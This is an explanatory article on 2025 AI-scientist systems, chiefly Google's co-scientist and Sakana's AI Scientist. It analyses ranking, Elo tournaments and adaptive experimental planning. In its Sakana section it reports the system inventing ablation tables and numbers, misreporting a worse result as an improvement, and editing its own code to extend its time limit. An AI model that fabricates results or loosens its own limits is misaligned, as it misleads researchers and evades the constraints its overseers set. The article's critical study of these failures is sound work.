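# AI co-scientist and AI scientist systems of 2025: how they work, what they claimed, and whether they plan experiments

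## Ranking many candidates and choosing the next experiment: two ways to search

During 2025 several groups presented software that, by their own account, carries out parts of scientific research. All of these systems use large language models, which are programs trained on very large amounts of text to write responses to written requests. Google's AI co-scientist, announced in February, takes a research goal in ordinary language and returns ranked hypotheses with proposals for testing them. The AI Scientist-v2, which the Tokyo company Sakana AI presented in April, writes and runs machine-learning experiments as computer code and turns the results into a paper. Robin, which the San Francisco nonprofit FutureHouse presented in May, proposes drugs for a disease and analyses data from experiments that people carry out. Kosmos, which FutureHouse's spinout Edison Scientific presented in November,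 takes a dataset and a research aim and writes a report after about 200 separate runs of literature search and data analysis.

Researchers ordinarily choose each experiment in light of the last one, which is called adaptive experimental planning. Generate-and-rank search instead produces many candidates and keeps those that score highest, with no new experimental results in between. If a system's hypothesis ranked first among several thousand, its success in the laboratory is evidence mainly about the scoring and the number of attempts. A chain of experiments, each chosen because of what the previous one showed, would be evidence of planning.

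### Agents, rollouts and test-time compute

A language model by itself only continues a text. Programmers turn it into an agent by running it in a loop controlled by a program. The program gives the model a task, instructions and a list of tools, such as web search or code execution. The model writes a request to use a tool, the program carries out the request and adds the output to the text, and the model writes its next request based on the updated text. The loop ends when the model writes a final answer or reaches its step limit. One complete run of an agent on one task is a rollout (the Kosmos papers also use "trajectory"). Because the model picks its words partly at random, two rollouts on the same task can end in different answers.

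The agents in a multi-agent system may all be the same model given different instructions, so that one writes hypotheses and another criticises them. *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, 2025) describes such a system, whose specialised agents all run on Google's Gemini.

Running more agents, or running them for longer, uses more test-time compute, which is the computation a system does while working on a question rather than during training. *VerifiAgent* (2025) lists sampling, deeper reasoning and adaptive search as ways to use it. Repeated sampling is the simplest. *VerifiAgent* summarises 2024 work by Brown and colleagues, who found that the chance of getting at least one correct answer rises roughly with the logarithm of the number of attempts. Each tenfold increase in attempts therefore raises that chance by about the same amount.

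Generating many candidates is useful only if the correct one can be identified. In programming, automated tests can do this quickly, but no such tests exist for a hypothesis about liver fibrosis, and the experiment may take months. A system that generates hypotheses therefore needs a faster substitute for the experiment, usually another language model's judgement, and the quality of its selections depends heavily on how accurate that judgement is.

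### The best of many candidates

Ranking more candidates raises the expected quality of the best one, but the returns fall quickly. Suppose that candidate quality follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A candidate picked at random has an expected quality of 0. With a perfect judge, the best of 10 candidates has an expected quality of about 1.5, the best of 100 about 2.5 and the best of 1,000 about 3.2. Going from 10 to 100 candidates therefore adds about one standard deviation, while the next 900 candidates add only 0.7.

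Real judges make mistakes, so let r be the correlation between a judge's scores and true quality. A perfect judge has r = 1, and one that scores at random has r = 0. If scores and quality are jointly normal, and each is measured in standard deviations from its mean, a candidate with score s has an expected quality of r × s. The top score among N candidates is on average the best-of-N figure above, so the winner's expected quality is r times that figure.

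| Candidates | Perfect judge | r = 0.7 | r = 0.5 | r = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 1.08 | 0.77 | 0.46 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.76 | 1.25 | 0.75 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 2.27 | 1.62 | 0.97 |

A judge with r = 0.5 choosing among 1,000 candidates does only slightly better than a perfect judge choosing among 10. With ten candidates, improving the judge from 0.5 to 0.7 helps as much as raising the number of candidates to about 40. Animal breeders have long used the same relation, called the breeder's equation, to predict how much of a selected parent's advantage will appear in its offspring. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) applies it to language-model systems that propose changes to themselves and keep whatever scores better.

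The winner's score also tends to be too high, even when the judge favours no candidate. A score is true quality plus an error, and the top candidate tends to be one whose error raised its score. Smith and Winkler (2006) studied this effect in decision analysis in *The Optimizer's Curse*. For example, if three options are all worth zero and each is estimated with an independent error of standard deviation one, the highest estimate is 0.85 on average.

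In the normal model the size of the exaggeration follows from r. A judge with r = 0.5 makes errors whose variance is three times the variance of quality itself, so the scores spread twice as widely as the qualities do. The best of 100 candidates then has an expected score of 2 × 2.51, or about 5.0, while its expected quality is 1.25. The difference, about 3.8, is pure selection. In general the overstatement is

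$$\frac{1 - r^2}{r} \times (\text{expected best of } N),$$

which is Hu and Tang's formula in units of true quality, for the case where errors are independent and average zero. It grows with the number of candidates, so a wider search makes the winning score less trustworthy even as it makes the winner better.

Hu and Tang also measured the effect. They had small language models rewrite their own instructions, kept a rewrite if it scored better on a fixed set of test questions, and separately scored the results on 600 questions not used for selection. In their preregistered study, the final score on the selection questions exceeded the score on the fresh questions by 13 to 20 percentage points when selection used 16 questions, and by 1 to 5 points when it used 256. In their exploratory runs, most proposals after the first rewrite did harm, and only 4 to 39 percent, depending on the setting,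 improved on the version they would have replaced. The prompts were for classifying questions and solving school mathematics, which are very different tasks from biology, but the effect requires only that scores are noisy and the highest is chosen.

In the normal model, a larger N never makes the expected winner worse. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), a study of language models tuned against a learned score, gives the same formula for selection on a noisy measure. It notes that true quality would always rise with the score if noise were the only problem, but in its experiments true quality did not always rise. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) traces the difference to the extremes of the distribution. More samples help as long as correct answers dominate among the very highest scores, but they hurt once flawed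 answers that the judge overrates become dominant there.

It is still reasonable to pick the top candidate. *Valuing Winners* (2026), on randomised experiments, distinguishes choosing the best option from estimating how good the chosen option is, and a decision-maker who only needs to choose can accept a biased estimate. The bias becomes a problem when people cite the winning score as evidence of quality. The remedy is to measure again on fresh data. Hu and Tang found that scoring the starting version and the current one on 64 unused questions removed the average bias, although single estimates were still off by about 6 points.

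The same caution applies to physical experiments. If 20 useless compounds each have a 5 percent chance of looking active in an assay, at least one will look active 64 percent of the time. A laboratory success therefore means little unless we know how many candidates were tested, and a repeat on new samples is stronger evidence than the original reading.

### Pairwise comparison and Elo ratings

A judge who gives each hypothesis a mark out of ten needs a scale that stays put from one hypothesis to the next. Pairwise comparison asks for less: shown two candidates, the judge says which is better. Among 100 candidates there are 4,950 possible pairs, so a ranking procedure has to work from a fraction of them. The Elo rating, which the physicist and chess master Arpad Elo devised for chess players, does this by giving each candidate a number and adjusting it after every match. For candidates A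 and B with ratings R_A and R_B, the expected score of A is

$$E_A = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

where a win counts 1, a loss 0 and a draw one half. After the match the rating of A becomes

$$R_A' = R_A + K\,(S_A - E_A)$$

with S_A the actual score and K a constant that sets how far one match can move a rating.

In a match between hypotheses rated 1200 and 1400, the lower-rated one has an expected score of 1/(1 + 10^0.5), or 0.24, and the higher-rated one 0.76. The winner always gains as many points as the loser loses. With K = 32, a common value in chess, the higher-rated hypothesis gains 32 × (1 − 0.76), about 7.7 points, if it wins, and the ratings become 1192.3 and 1407.7. If the lower-rated hypothesis wins, it gains 32 × (1 − 0.24), about 24.3 points, and the ratings become 1224.3 and 1375.7.

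The formula uses only differences between ratings, so a rating has no meaning outside the pool of candidates and the judge that produced it. A hypothesis can reach 1600 because it is good or because its competitors are poor. More matches average out the judge's random errors, which raises r, but they don't remove a consistent bias, such as one toward long or confident proposals, because it favors the same kind of proposal in every match.

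When the judge is a language model, a rising rating is limited evidence that the hypotheses are improving. Gottweis and colleagues tracked the ratings of hypotheses over 203 research goals and found that they rose as the system spent more computation. This shows that the judge preferred the later hypotheses to the earlier ones. Whether the later ones were also more often true depends on r, which can be determined only by a measurement from outside the tournament. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI scientists, cautions that debates, Elo tournaments and reviewer agents all come down to one model grading another.

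### Choosing an experiment for what it would teach

In adaptive experimental planning the results come back before the next choice. Statisticians have a standard measure of how good such a choice is. *Bayesian Adaptive Exploration* traces it to Dennis Lindley, who in 1956 proposed comparing experiments by the information they could be expected to yield. In the notation of Rainforth, Foster and colleagues (2023), in *Modern Bayesian Experimental Design*, θ is the unknown quantity, ξ the design of the experiment and y its outcome. The expected information gain is

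$$\mathrm{EIG}(\xi) = \mathbb{E}_{p(y|\xi)}\big[\,H[p(\theta)] - H[p(\theta \mid y, \xi)]\,\big].$$

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. A fair coin has 1 bit of entropy, and 1,024 equally likely possibilities have 10 bits. Before running the experiment, one computes the gain by working out how much each possible outcome would reduce uncertainty about θ and averaging these reductions, weighted by the probability of each outcome. If the outcome is certain in advance, the gain is zero.

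Suppose a drug kills cells above some threshold dose, which is equally likely to be at any of 1,024 positions in a range of doses. A test at one dose shows without error whether the threshold is above or below it. A test in the middle of the range has two equally likely outcomes, so it yields 1 bit of information. A test a quarter of the way up yields 0.81 bits, and one at the very end yields about 0.01. Testing in the middle, discarding the half that the result rules out, and repeating this on the remaining half finds the threshold in 10 tests.

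If the experimenter must instead fix all the tests beforehand, as one batch, certainty requires all 1,023. The threshold might be at either of any two neighbouring positions, and only one test can tell which. Ten tests spread evenly along the ladder would only narrow the threshold down to about 93 positions. *Interactive Submodular Set Cover* (2010) uses this kind of threshold to prove that a plan without feedback can require exponentially more tests than the best plan with feedback. It also notes that in some related problems, adapting to feedback improves on a fixed plan by no more than a constant factor.

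Feedback from even one round can greatly reduce the number of tests needed. In the first round, 31 tests can cut the ladder into 32 blocks of 32 positions. In the second, 31 more can find the position inside the right block, for a total of 62. In biology, a round may take weeks and a laboratory can run many tests side by side, so an experimenter in a hurry may sensibly prefer two rounds of 31 tests to ten rounds of one.

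Huan, Jagalur and Marzouk (2024) point out in *Optimal experimental design* that a computer can search for a good batch of experiments in stages, improving the design each time, without any feedback, because nobody observes an experiment between stages. Similarly, a language-model agent can draft, criticise and rewrite a hypothesis fifty times without learning anything new about cells. Reading a paper it had not yet seen does add information, but only from experiments that someone else has already done.

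Calculating information gain also requires a probability model of what each experiment might show. Rainforth and colleagues warn that the calculation's usefulness depends on how well that model matches reality, and they say rules of thumb may do better where nobody can build a good one. A system can therefore plan adaptively without calculating information gain, as long as different results would lead it to different next experiments.

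### Looking further than one step

A greedy strategy always picks the experiment with the largest immediate gain. It uses feedback, and in the threshold example no strategy does better. In other cases it chooses poorly because it ignores what an experiment makes possible later.

Suppose a laboratory wants to know which of 20,000 genes switches on a gene of interest. It could build a reporter cell line, whose cells are altered to glow whenever the gene of interest is active. Building the line reveals nothing about which gene does the switching, so it has zero expected information gain on that question and a greedy planner will never choose it. Once the cells exist, though, the laboratory can screen thousands of genes at a time. To use invented figures, suppose testing genes by hand yields half a bit of information a week, while the reporter line takes four weeks to build and then yields two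 bits a week. After ten weeks, a laboratory that built the reporter line has 12 bits and one that tested by hand has 5. If the project has to stop after four weeks, the first has 0 bits and the second has 2, so building the reporter line was a mistake.

Look-ahead means choosing an experiment partly for the later experiments it makes possible or useful. Huan and colleagues express it by a recursion. If s is the current state and k counts the experiments done so far, the value of the best plan from there on is

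$$V_k(s) = \max_{\xi}\ \mathbb{E}_{y}\big[\,\text{immediate gain} + V_{k+1}(s')\,\big]$$

where s′ is the state after the experiment. The state includes what the experimenter believes and also the physical situation. Building the reporter line leaves the beliefs as they were and changes the physical situation, so all of its value sits in the second term, which a greedy planner drops. The subscript on V reflects something else the example shows: the best next step depends on how many steps remain. Huan and colleagues give a case from fluid mechanics, where the first experiment selects an obstacle to place in a flow and the next one selects where on that obstacle to mount a pressure sensor.

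Huan and colleagues describe batch design as coordinating experiments without using feedback, and greedy sequential design as using feedback without looking ahead. Full sequential design uses feedback and looks ahead, but it is hard to compute because the planner has to consider every possible result, every response to it, and so on through the last experiment.

*Efficient nonmyopic active search with applications in drug and materials discovery* (2018) shows the difference on a toy problem. The task was to find as many target points as possible in 200 picks, with one cluster of targets in the centre of the search area and others in its corners. A policy that looked two steps ahead collected the targets around the centre and rarely reached the corners. A policy that accounted for all the remaining picks spent some of them on exploring and found about 40 more targets on average.

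### Four questions for each system

The differences between the two kinds of search come down to four questions that one can put to any of these systems.

1. Do experimental results return to it? If none do, the system is doing generate-and-rank search, however many rounds of criticism its agents go through. A result can come from a wet lab, where people work with real cells or chemicals, or from code that the system runs itself.
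2. Do the results change what it tries next? A system can receive data and merely write them up. The telling comparison is with what it would have proposed had the experiment come out the other way.
3. Does it weigh later steps? Signs of this would be a step that yields nothing by itself and pays off afterwards, or a choice that shifts when the remaining budget does.
4. Who makes the final selection? People may choose which hypotheses go to the laboratory, which manuscript goes to reviewers or which findings appear in the announcement, and the number they chose from belongs beside the result.

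## The forerunner of August 2024: Sakana's first AI Scientist and its outside audit

Sakana AI presented its first AI Scientist in August 2024, six months before Google announced its co-scientist. The company built it with researchers at Oxford and the University of British Columbia to automate a whole machine-learning study, from the idea to a reviewed manuscript. Machine learning was a suitable field because its experiments are computer programs that need no laboratory. *The AI Scientist* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2024) describes the system as the first comprehensive framework for fully automatic scientific discovery.

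### From template to manuscript

Every run started from a human-written template containing a small working experiment in code, a script for plotting the results and the skeleton of a paper. Lu and colleagues prepared three templates. One trained diffusion models, which generate data by removing noise step by step, on two-dimensional shapes such as the outline of a dinosaur. Another trained a small language model on Shakespeare and other text. The third studied grokking, in which a network suddenly begins to solve new examples long after memorising its training examples.

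The program gave a language model the template's code and one or two example ideas, and prompted it for a new idea. It added each new idea to a list and prompted the model again with the whole list, until it had 50 new ideas. Each idea had a title, an outline of the experiment, and the model's own ratings, from 1 to 10, of the idea's interestingness, feasibility and novelty. Lu and colleagues noticed that these ratings tended to be too high.

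The model then searched the literature to check whether each idea was novel. It wrote queries for Semantic Scholar, a database of scientific papers, and read the abstracts of the top ten results. It could search up to ten times before deciding, and the system dropped ideas that failed the check.

Aider, a coding assistant that runs on a language model, did the experimental work. It received the idea and the results of the unmodified template, listed up to five experiments and edited the code for the first. The program ran the code and gave Aider the numbers. Aider wrote notes on them and edited the code for the next experiment. At the end it wrote plotting code and described each figure in words, because no stage of the system could process images.

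Aider then filled in the blank paper section by section from its notes. The system had 20 rounds to find work to cite, one more round of revision and five attempts to fix formatting errors. Finally, an agent running on OpenAI's GPT-4o scored the paper on the review form of NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. Lu and colleagues reported that this reviewer matched real acceptance decisions about as well as human reviewers do.

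### How many ideas became papers

Lu and colleagues ran each of the three templates with four language models, for a total of twelve runs of 51 or 52 ideas each, including the examples. The table shows each model's totals across the three templates.

| Model | Ideas | Judged novel | Experiments completed | Papers | Approximate cost per paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 154 | 146 | 83 | 83 | $9 |
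| GPT-4o | 154 | 136 | 69 | 45 | $20 |
| DeepSeek Coder | 154 | 125 | 93 | 90 | $0.33 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 154 | 108 | 72 | 72 | $5 |

Slightly under half of the 616 ideas became papers. Most of the others failed at the experiment stage, which eliminated about 200 of the 515 ideas judged novel. GPT-4o also failed to turn 24 of its 69 completed experiments into papers, mainly because its LaTeX typesetting code often would not compile.

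In its launch post, Sakana AI put the cost at about $15 per paper. That is a fair round figure for the two stronger models, although a GPT-4o paper cost more and a Claude paper less. It is mostly fees for using the language models and excludes the time people spent writing the templates.

The papers scored poorly even with the system's own reviewer. Mean scores in the twelve runs ranged from 2.0 to 4.05, while an accepted NeurIPS paper averages about 6 from human reviewers. The best score in any run was 6, which Claude Sonnet 3.5 reached on the diffusion template. The claim that the system can produce papers good enough for a top conference rests on the highest of 290 scores from an imperfect reviewer, and the highest scores in such a set tend to be too high. Lu and colleagues advised readers not to take the papers' scientific content at face value, but to treat the papers as hints of ideas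 worth following up.

### The audit by Beel, Kan and Baumgart

In February 2025 Beel, Kan and Baumgart, who had no part in the project, published *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist for Autonomous Research*, which tested the system on a problem they chose. They asked it for ways to reduce the energy use of recommender systems, the programs that suggest films or products. They had expected to start from a written request alone but found that they first had to write a template. This template trained a simple algorithm to predict film ratings on a standard dataset of 100,000 ratings. They used GPT-4o, supplied two example ideas and let the system generate ten more.

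The novelty check passed all twelve ideas, although at least four were already known. One was micro-batching, in which a model updates itself after each small group of training examples. Another was e-fold cross-validation, which saves energy by adjusting how many times a model is tested on different splits of the data. Beel's group had already published papers on e-fold cross-validation, and Semantic Scholar listed them under that exact name. The auditors had supplied two of the four known ideas as examples, so those two show a flaw in the check but not in the idea generator. The check had rejected some ideas in earlier trials, so it did not pass everything automatically.

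Five of the twelve experiments (42 percent) failed because of coding errors that Aider could not fix, often cycling through flawed versions of the same code. With only twelve experiments, the 95 percent confidence interval for the failure rate is wide, from about 15 to 72 percent. But Lu and colleagues found a similar rate in a much larger sample. With GPT-4o, the system never completed experiments for 67 of the 136 ideas (49 percent) that passed their novelty check. The auditors' unfamiliarity with the system is therefore unlikely to be the main cause of the failures.

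Some of the experiments that did run were meaningless. The one on e-fold cross-validation was supposed to compare four settings but used the same setting throughout. It also never re-ran the standard method for comparison, yet the paper reported that e-fold performed better, which it cannot do by design. Another paper claimed an energy-efficient algorithm because training time fell from 116 to 115 seconds, although memory use rose and nobody tested whether the one-second difference was due to chance.

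All seven surviving experiments became manuscripts of six to eight pages. Four contained wrong or invented numbers, and four had structural faults such as missing figures, repeated passages or the placeholder "Conclusions Here". The median paper cited five works, and only five of the 34 references across all seven papers dated from 2020 or later. The system's own reviewer rejected all seven, but it missed the worst errors and instead criticized things like the use of a single dataset, which came from the auditors' template. It also rejected four of five human-written papers that real reviewers had accepted, so its rejections are weak evidence about the quality of the seven.

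Beel and colleagues compared the manuscripts to the work of an unmotivated undergraduate rushing to meet a deadline, but they were impressed by the low price. The language model cost $42, or $6 per manuscript. People spent 15 hours writing the template and about 10 more on example ideas, reading outputs and refining results. That comes to about 3.5 hours per manuscript, or a little over 4 including the five hours of installation. The auditors guessed that an experienced researcher would need 10 to 20 hours to write a paper of similar quality. A longer run would spread the template's 15 hours over more papers, but people would also have more papers to check.

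The audit covered one template, one dataset and one model, and Lu and colleagues had already found that Claude Sonnet 3.5 wrote better papers than GPT-4o. So its figures may somewhat understate the manuscript quality the system can reach at its best.

### Faults of the pipeline and faults of the models

Some of these faults came from the language models of 2024 and others from the pipeline, the fixed sequence of programs and instructions around them. Lu and colleagues ran the same pipeline with four models, which helps to separate the two. The trouble with LaTeX came largely from GPT-4o, since every experiment that Claude completed became a paper. DeepSeek Coder and Llama often left out whole sections. Lu and colleagues also report that the system had difficulty telling which of two numbers was larger, which they describe as a known weakness of language models.

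The need for a template was plainly a fault of the pipeline, as was its inability to see figures, because the designers had not used the models' ability to read images. The small number of experiments allowed left little room for fair comparisons, such as between two networks of equal size, and no step checked whether the code implemented the idea. The standard instructions also told Aider that it need not re-run the baseline, which may have contributed to the false result on e-fold cross-validation.

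Invented results came from both the instructions and the model. An early version of the instructions required ablation studies, which remove one component of a method to measure what it contributes. When the system had not run any, the model sometimes made up a whole table of them. Lu and colleagues stopped this by telling it to include only results it had observed. Other invention evidently continued, since the audit found four papers with wrong or invented numbers. The thin reference lists probably resulted more from the model's choice of queries and papers than from the pipeline's search limit of 20 rounds.

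The second version, in April 2025, mainly addressed faults in the pipeline. In *The AI Scientist-v2*, Yamada, Lange and colleagues (2025) criticised the first version for its dependence on templates and its "short-sighted" experiments. The new system wrote its own starting code and explored several lines of experiment in parallel. They also moved the literature search into the idea stage and added a model that could criticise figures. In *Are Sakana lying about the independence on code templates?*, the blogger lovkush objected that the new version still took human-written code as input when generating ideas, but granted that this code was generic and far less central than before.

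Better models were expected to fix much of the rest. In *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research*, Lu, Lu and colleagues (2026) found that their automated reviewer gave higher scores to papers produced by newer models, but they still listed incorrect implementations and inaccurate citations among the common failures.

### What a result could change

This system ran its own code, so it did receive the results of its experiments. When an experiment crashed or exceeded its two-hour limit, the program sent the error to Aider, which could repair the code and try again, up to four times. If the repairs failed, the idea produced no paper. In some cases the system edited the code to extend the time limit, when it should have made the experiment faster.

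After a disappointing or surprising result, Aider could change the next of the five runs by altering the method, trying another setting or adding a measurement. The idea stayed fixed, as did the datasets, since the system could not download new ones. Each edit built on the previous one, so the system had no procedure for abandoning a bad direction and returning to an earlier version.

Lu and colleagues give one example of the system changing its next step in response to a result. The system was testing a diffusion model with two branches, one for overall shape and one for detail, and a small extra network that set the balance between them. After poor early results it revised the extra network, and the error on the dinosaur shape ended 12.8 percent below the baseline. This is adaptive experimental planning on a small scale, but it depended on reading the results correctly, and the system described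 a rise in error on another shape, from 0.090 to 0.093, as a "3.3% improvement" in its paper on the experiment.

How much replanning usually happened is less clear. Lu and colleagues wrote in 2024 that Aider re-planned after each result, but in 2026 that the template-based system carried out its plan "in linear order". Either description could fit Aider's instructions, which were to list all its experiments first and, after each run, to implement the next item on the list.

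Beel and colleagues measured how much the code changed in the seven experiments that ran. The first round of editing added an average of 529 characters to a template of 6,260, and the next four rounds added 118, 83, 66 and 21. In four of the seven experiments, the length of the code changed by no more than four characters in total after the first round. Character counts miss some edits that can matter a great deal, such as replacing one number with another of the same length. Even so, the counts suggest that in most of these studies the system settled its method before it had any results of its own. In the experiment on adaptive learning rates, however, most of the new code came in the second and third rounds.

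In the reported experiments, the results of one idea had no influence on the next. Lu and colleagues generated all the ideas first, without waiting for any paper to be finished, so that they could run the studies in parallel. The fiftieth idea could therefore differ from the first 49 but could not build on their results. The design did allow for feedback, since the list of earlier ideas shown to the model could include review scores of finished papers, and Sakana's launch post advertised an open-ended loop in which earlier ideas and feedback improved later ones. Lu and colleagues saw no drop in average review scores when they skipped this feedback, so there is no sign that it had been helping. They also found that different runs, and even different models, often produced very similar ideas.

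The system therefore searched by generating and ranking ideas, with a short adaptive stage within each idea. It did little planning ahead. Aider was told how many runs it had and could in principle have used one to prepare for another, but its instructions did not include this.

Lu and colleagues themselves chose which ten of the 290 papers to discuss. These ten scored from 3 to 5, and the team examined the two-branch diffusion study most closely. Beel and colleagues instead gave figures for all twelve ideas and all seven manuscripts.

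## Google's AI co-scientist, February 2025: how the tournament of hypotheses works

Google's AI co-scientist reads papers, writes hypotheses, criticises them and enters them in a tournament judged by a language model. Unlike Sakana's first system, it runs no experiments itself. Scientists receive a ranked list of hypotheses and decide what to test.

Google released a preprint on the system in February 2025. The peer-reviewed paper by Gottweis and colleagues appeared in *Nature* on 19 May 2026, fourteen months after the journal received it. It comes with the agents' instructions and a pseudocode outline of the program, but Google has not released the source code.

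### From a research goal to a queue of tasks

Gottweis and colleagues explain the system with an example about amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling the muscles. A scientist asks for a new hypothesis on how ALS might arise from phosphorylation of the nuclear pore complex. Phosphorylation is the attachment of phosphate groups to a protein, and the nuclear pore complex is a channel through which molecules enter and leave a cell's nucleus. Such a request can be a single sentence or a long document with hundreds of papers attached.

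The system first turns the request into a list of constraints, preferences and criteria. By default, a hypothesis should fit the goal, have no obvious flaws, and be new, testable and safe to pursue. The scientist can add criteria, for instance that the experiments suit a particular laboratory. The tournament judge later applies the same list.

A Supervisor agent then sets up a queue of tasks, such as writing a hypothesis, reviewing one or playing a match, and worker processes carry them out in parallel. It periodically computes how many hypotheses exist, how many await review, how far the tournament has progressed, and whether new or refined hypotheses are doing better. It uses these statistics to divide computing time among the agents and to decide when to stop. If refined hypotheses keep winning, for example, it can assign more tasks to refinement.

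Google DeepMind's *Co-Scientist* (2026), a post announcing wider access to the system, calls the Supervisor an "adaptive planner". The term is fair for how it manages computation, since its choices depend on what has happened in the run. But it plans the agents' work, and no experiment takes place between its choices.

### Writing and reviewing hypotheses

The Generation agent produces hypotheses in several ways. It can search the web for papers, summarise them and build on the summary. It can simulate a debate among experts and keep the hypothesis the debate ends with. It can also look for intermediate assumptions that would lead to a discovery if true, and combine them into one hypothesis. Later in the run, it can read the existing hypotheses and look for areas they leave out.

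Suppose, as an invented example, that for the ALS goal it hypothesizes that an overactive enzyme attaches too many phosphate groups to the pore, so too few proteins reach the nucleus and the nerve cells die. The Reflection agent reviews this hypothesis in stages. A quick review without web search discards hypotheses that are plainly flawed, already known or unsafe. The rest get a full review with a literature search. A deeper check splits the hypothesis into its assumptions, such as that the enzyme is active in these nerve cells and that extra phosphate slows transport, and assesses each one separately. If an assumption is false, the agent decides whether the whole hypothesis depends on it or a revision could fix the problem.

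Reflection can also check whether the hypothesis explains puzzling results in published experiments better than existing accounts do. Gottweis and colleagues note that this review often finds nothing important, as in their ALS example. In another review, which they call a simulation, the language model works through the proposed mechanism or experiment step by step to look for points where the mechanism or experiment could fail. The simulation relies on their assumption that such models have learned enough science to predict what would happen.

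According to Google DeepMind, most of the system's computation goes into checking hypotheses.

### How a match works

Every hypothesis enters the tournament with an Elo rating of 1200, which rises with each win and falls with each loss. The Ranking agent compares two hypotheses at a time and picks a winner. For top-ranked hypotheses, it runs a debate of several turns about their novelty, correctness and testability, while lower-ranked ones get a single-turn comparison, which uses less compute. The debate also reduces positional bias, the tendency of a language model to favour an option because of its place in the prompt.

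The choice of opponents also saves computation. A Proximity agent measures how similar the hypotheses are, and the Ranking agent is more likely to pair similar ones, while also giving priority to new hypotheses and the current leaders. In the ALS example, it would pair two hypotheses about different enzymes as the cause more often than it would pair either with one about a missing structural protein.

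Gottweis and colleagues found that the more alike two hypotheses are, the closer their quality scores tend to be. Pairing similar hypotheses therefore produces close matches, which are more informative than matches with an obvious winner. But it also leaves fewer matches between hypotheses of different kinds. A 50-point gap between an enzyme hypothesis and a structural one may rest on far fewer comparisons than the same gap between two enzyme hypotheses.

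Google DeepMind says the tournament draws on principles from AlphaGo, its Go-playing program, which improved by playing against itself. A program that wins more games is better at Go because the rules determine the winner. But a language model judges the matches between hypotheses, so a hypothesis that wins more of them is better by that model's standards.

### New entries and written feedback

The Evolution agent writes new hypotheses based on the top-ranked ones. It may look up papers to fill a gap in the reasoning, combine the best parts of several hypotheses, simplify one to make it easier to test, or deliberately move away from the existing ideas. Each revision enters the tournament as a separate competitor with a rating of 1200, even if the original is rated 1500. The original stays in the tournament unchanged, so a bad revision can't spoil it.

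The Meta-review agent reads the reviews and debates and summarises the recurring points in a critique. The program adds this critique to the other agents' prompts in the next round, which changes their behaviour without retraining the model. Gottweis and colleagues give the example of a search for ALS drugs in which perhaps 90 percent of reviews mention that a candidate can't pass from the blood into the brain. The critique then includes a reminder for the reviewer to check this every time.

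At the end of the run, the same agent writes an overview of the leading hypotheses. It suggests experiments for each research area and names specialists who could review the ideas. It can also format the overview as a grant application.

### What information the loops carry

Several feedback loops run at once, and they draw on very different kinds of information.

| What comes back | What it affects | Where the information comes from |
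|---|---|---|
| Papers and database entries | New hypotheses, reviews and revisions | Experiments that other people have already done |
| Output of specialised models, such as the protein-structure predictor AlphaFold | Refinement of hypotheses | Predictions of a model trained on earlier data |
| Match results and ratings | Choice of hypotheses to refine, division of computing time | A language model's judgement |
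| The Meta-review critique | Prompts of all the agents | A summary of a language model's judgements |
| The scientist's reviews, ideas and revised goals | Ranking, refinement and direction of the run | The scientist, who may include new laboratory results |

A paper showing that the enzyme is inactive in the relevant nerve cells would be strong evidence against the invented ALS hypothesis. Match results and critiques add no such evidence, but they can reveal a contradiction or a consequence of published findings that nobody had worked out.

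It takes a new experiment to find out how blocking the enzyme affects a nerve cell. The system receives the result only if a scientist enters it, for example in a revised goal, a review, or a private collection of papers and data that the agents can search.

### Ratings over time and against other models

Gottweis and colleagues tracked Elo ratings over the 203 research goals, most of them in biomedicine, by dividing each run into ten consecutive parts. For each part they took the highest rating and the average of the ten highest, then averaged these figures across the goals. Both rose during the runs.

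Elo points only pass from loser to winner, so if every hypothesis starts at 1200, the pool's average stays at 1200 however good the hypotheses become. The top ratings can rise even if later hypotheses are not true more often, because the Evolution agent starts from past winners and the Meta-review critique describes faults that recur in reviews and debates.

Seven biomedical researchers had written 15 of the goals and given their best guess at an answer to each. Gottweis and colleagues entered these guesses in the tournament, along with answers from five other models: Google's Gemini 2.0 Pro and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, OpenAI's o1 and o3-mini-high, and DeepSeek R1. With enough computation, the co-scientist's ratings overtook those of the other models. In a caption, Gottweis and colleagues also claim that the co-scientist's hypotheses were of higher quality than those of human experts,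 but this too rests on Elo ratings from the system's own judge.

The other models also used much less computation, and o3-mini-high and DeepSeek R1 were still competitive. The comparison therefore can't separate any benefit of a better arrangement of agents from any benefit of more attempts. In a fairer test, o3-mini-high would use the same amount of computation to write as many hypotheses as it could, and the best of them would be entered.

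In a related test, the system refined the experts' guesses. The ratings of these guesses also rose, and later in the runs they rose further than those of the system's own hypotheses. Gottweis and colleagues call this finding preliminary.

"Towards an AI co-scientist" reports no sign of Elo ratings levelling off on the 15 goals and suggests that more computation could bring further gains. But Elo has no upper limit, and ratings can keep rising as long as the judge prefers newer entries, so the lack of a plateau is weak evidence of how much real improvement is left.

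### What the experts preferred

For 11 of the 15 goals, the experts who wrote them also assessed the answers. Each expert saw outputs from the co-scientist, Gemini 2.0 Pro, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking and o1 in random order, without knowing which system had produced which. They ranked the four outputs from 1 (best) to 4 and rated their novelty and impact from 1 to 5.

The co-scientist had the best average rank, 2.36. Gottweis and colleagues report that its average ratings for novelty (3.64) and impact (3.09) were also the highest of the four.

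The co-scientist's mean rank of 2.36 over 11 goals is only slightly better than 2.5, the average when experts rank four outputs without ties. If the experts had ranked the outputs at random, the best of the four systems would typically have had a mean rank of about 2.1, a larger lead than the co-scientist's.

So the rankings give no good evidence that experts preferred it, although 11 goals are too few to rule out a moderate advantage. Readers could misinterpret the error bars in the paper's chart, which show probable errors and so have only a 50 percent chance of covering the true value. A 95 percent interval would be almost three times as wide. Gottweis and colleagues say that these small evaluations do not allow reliable conclusions.

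### What each agent contributes

The *Nature* paper also reports ablations of the individual agents. The clearest result concerns the novelty check, a weak point of Sakana's first system. Gottweis and colleagues gave the Reflection agent a set of published ideas, which should score low on novelty. The agent's average score for them was 6.14 out of 10 without web search and 2.38 with it. The search covers only open-access literature, so the agent may still rate an idea from a paywalled paper as new.

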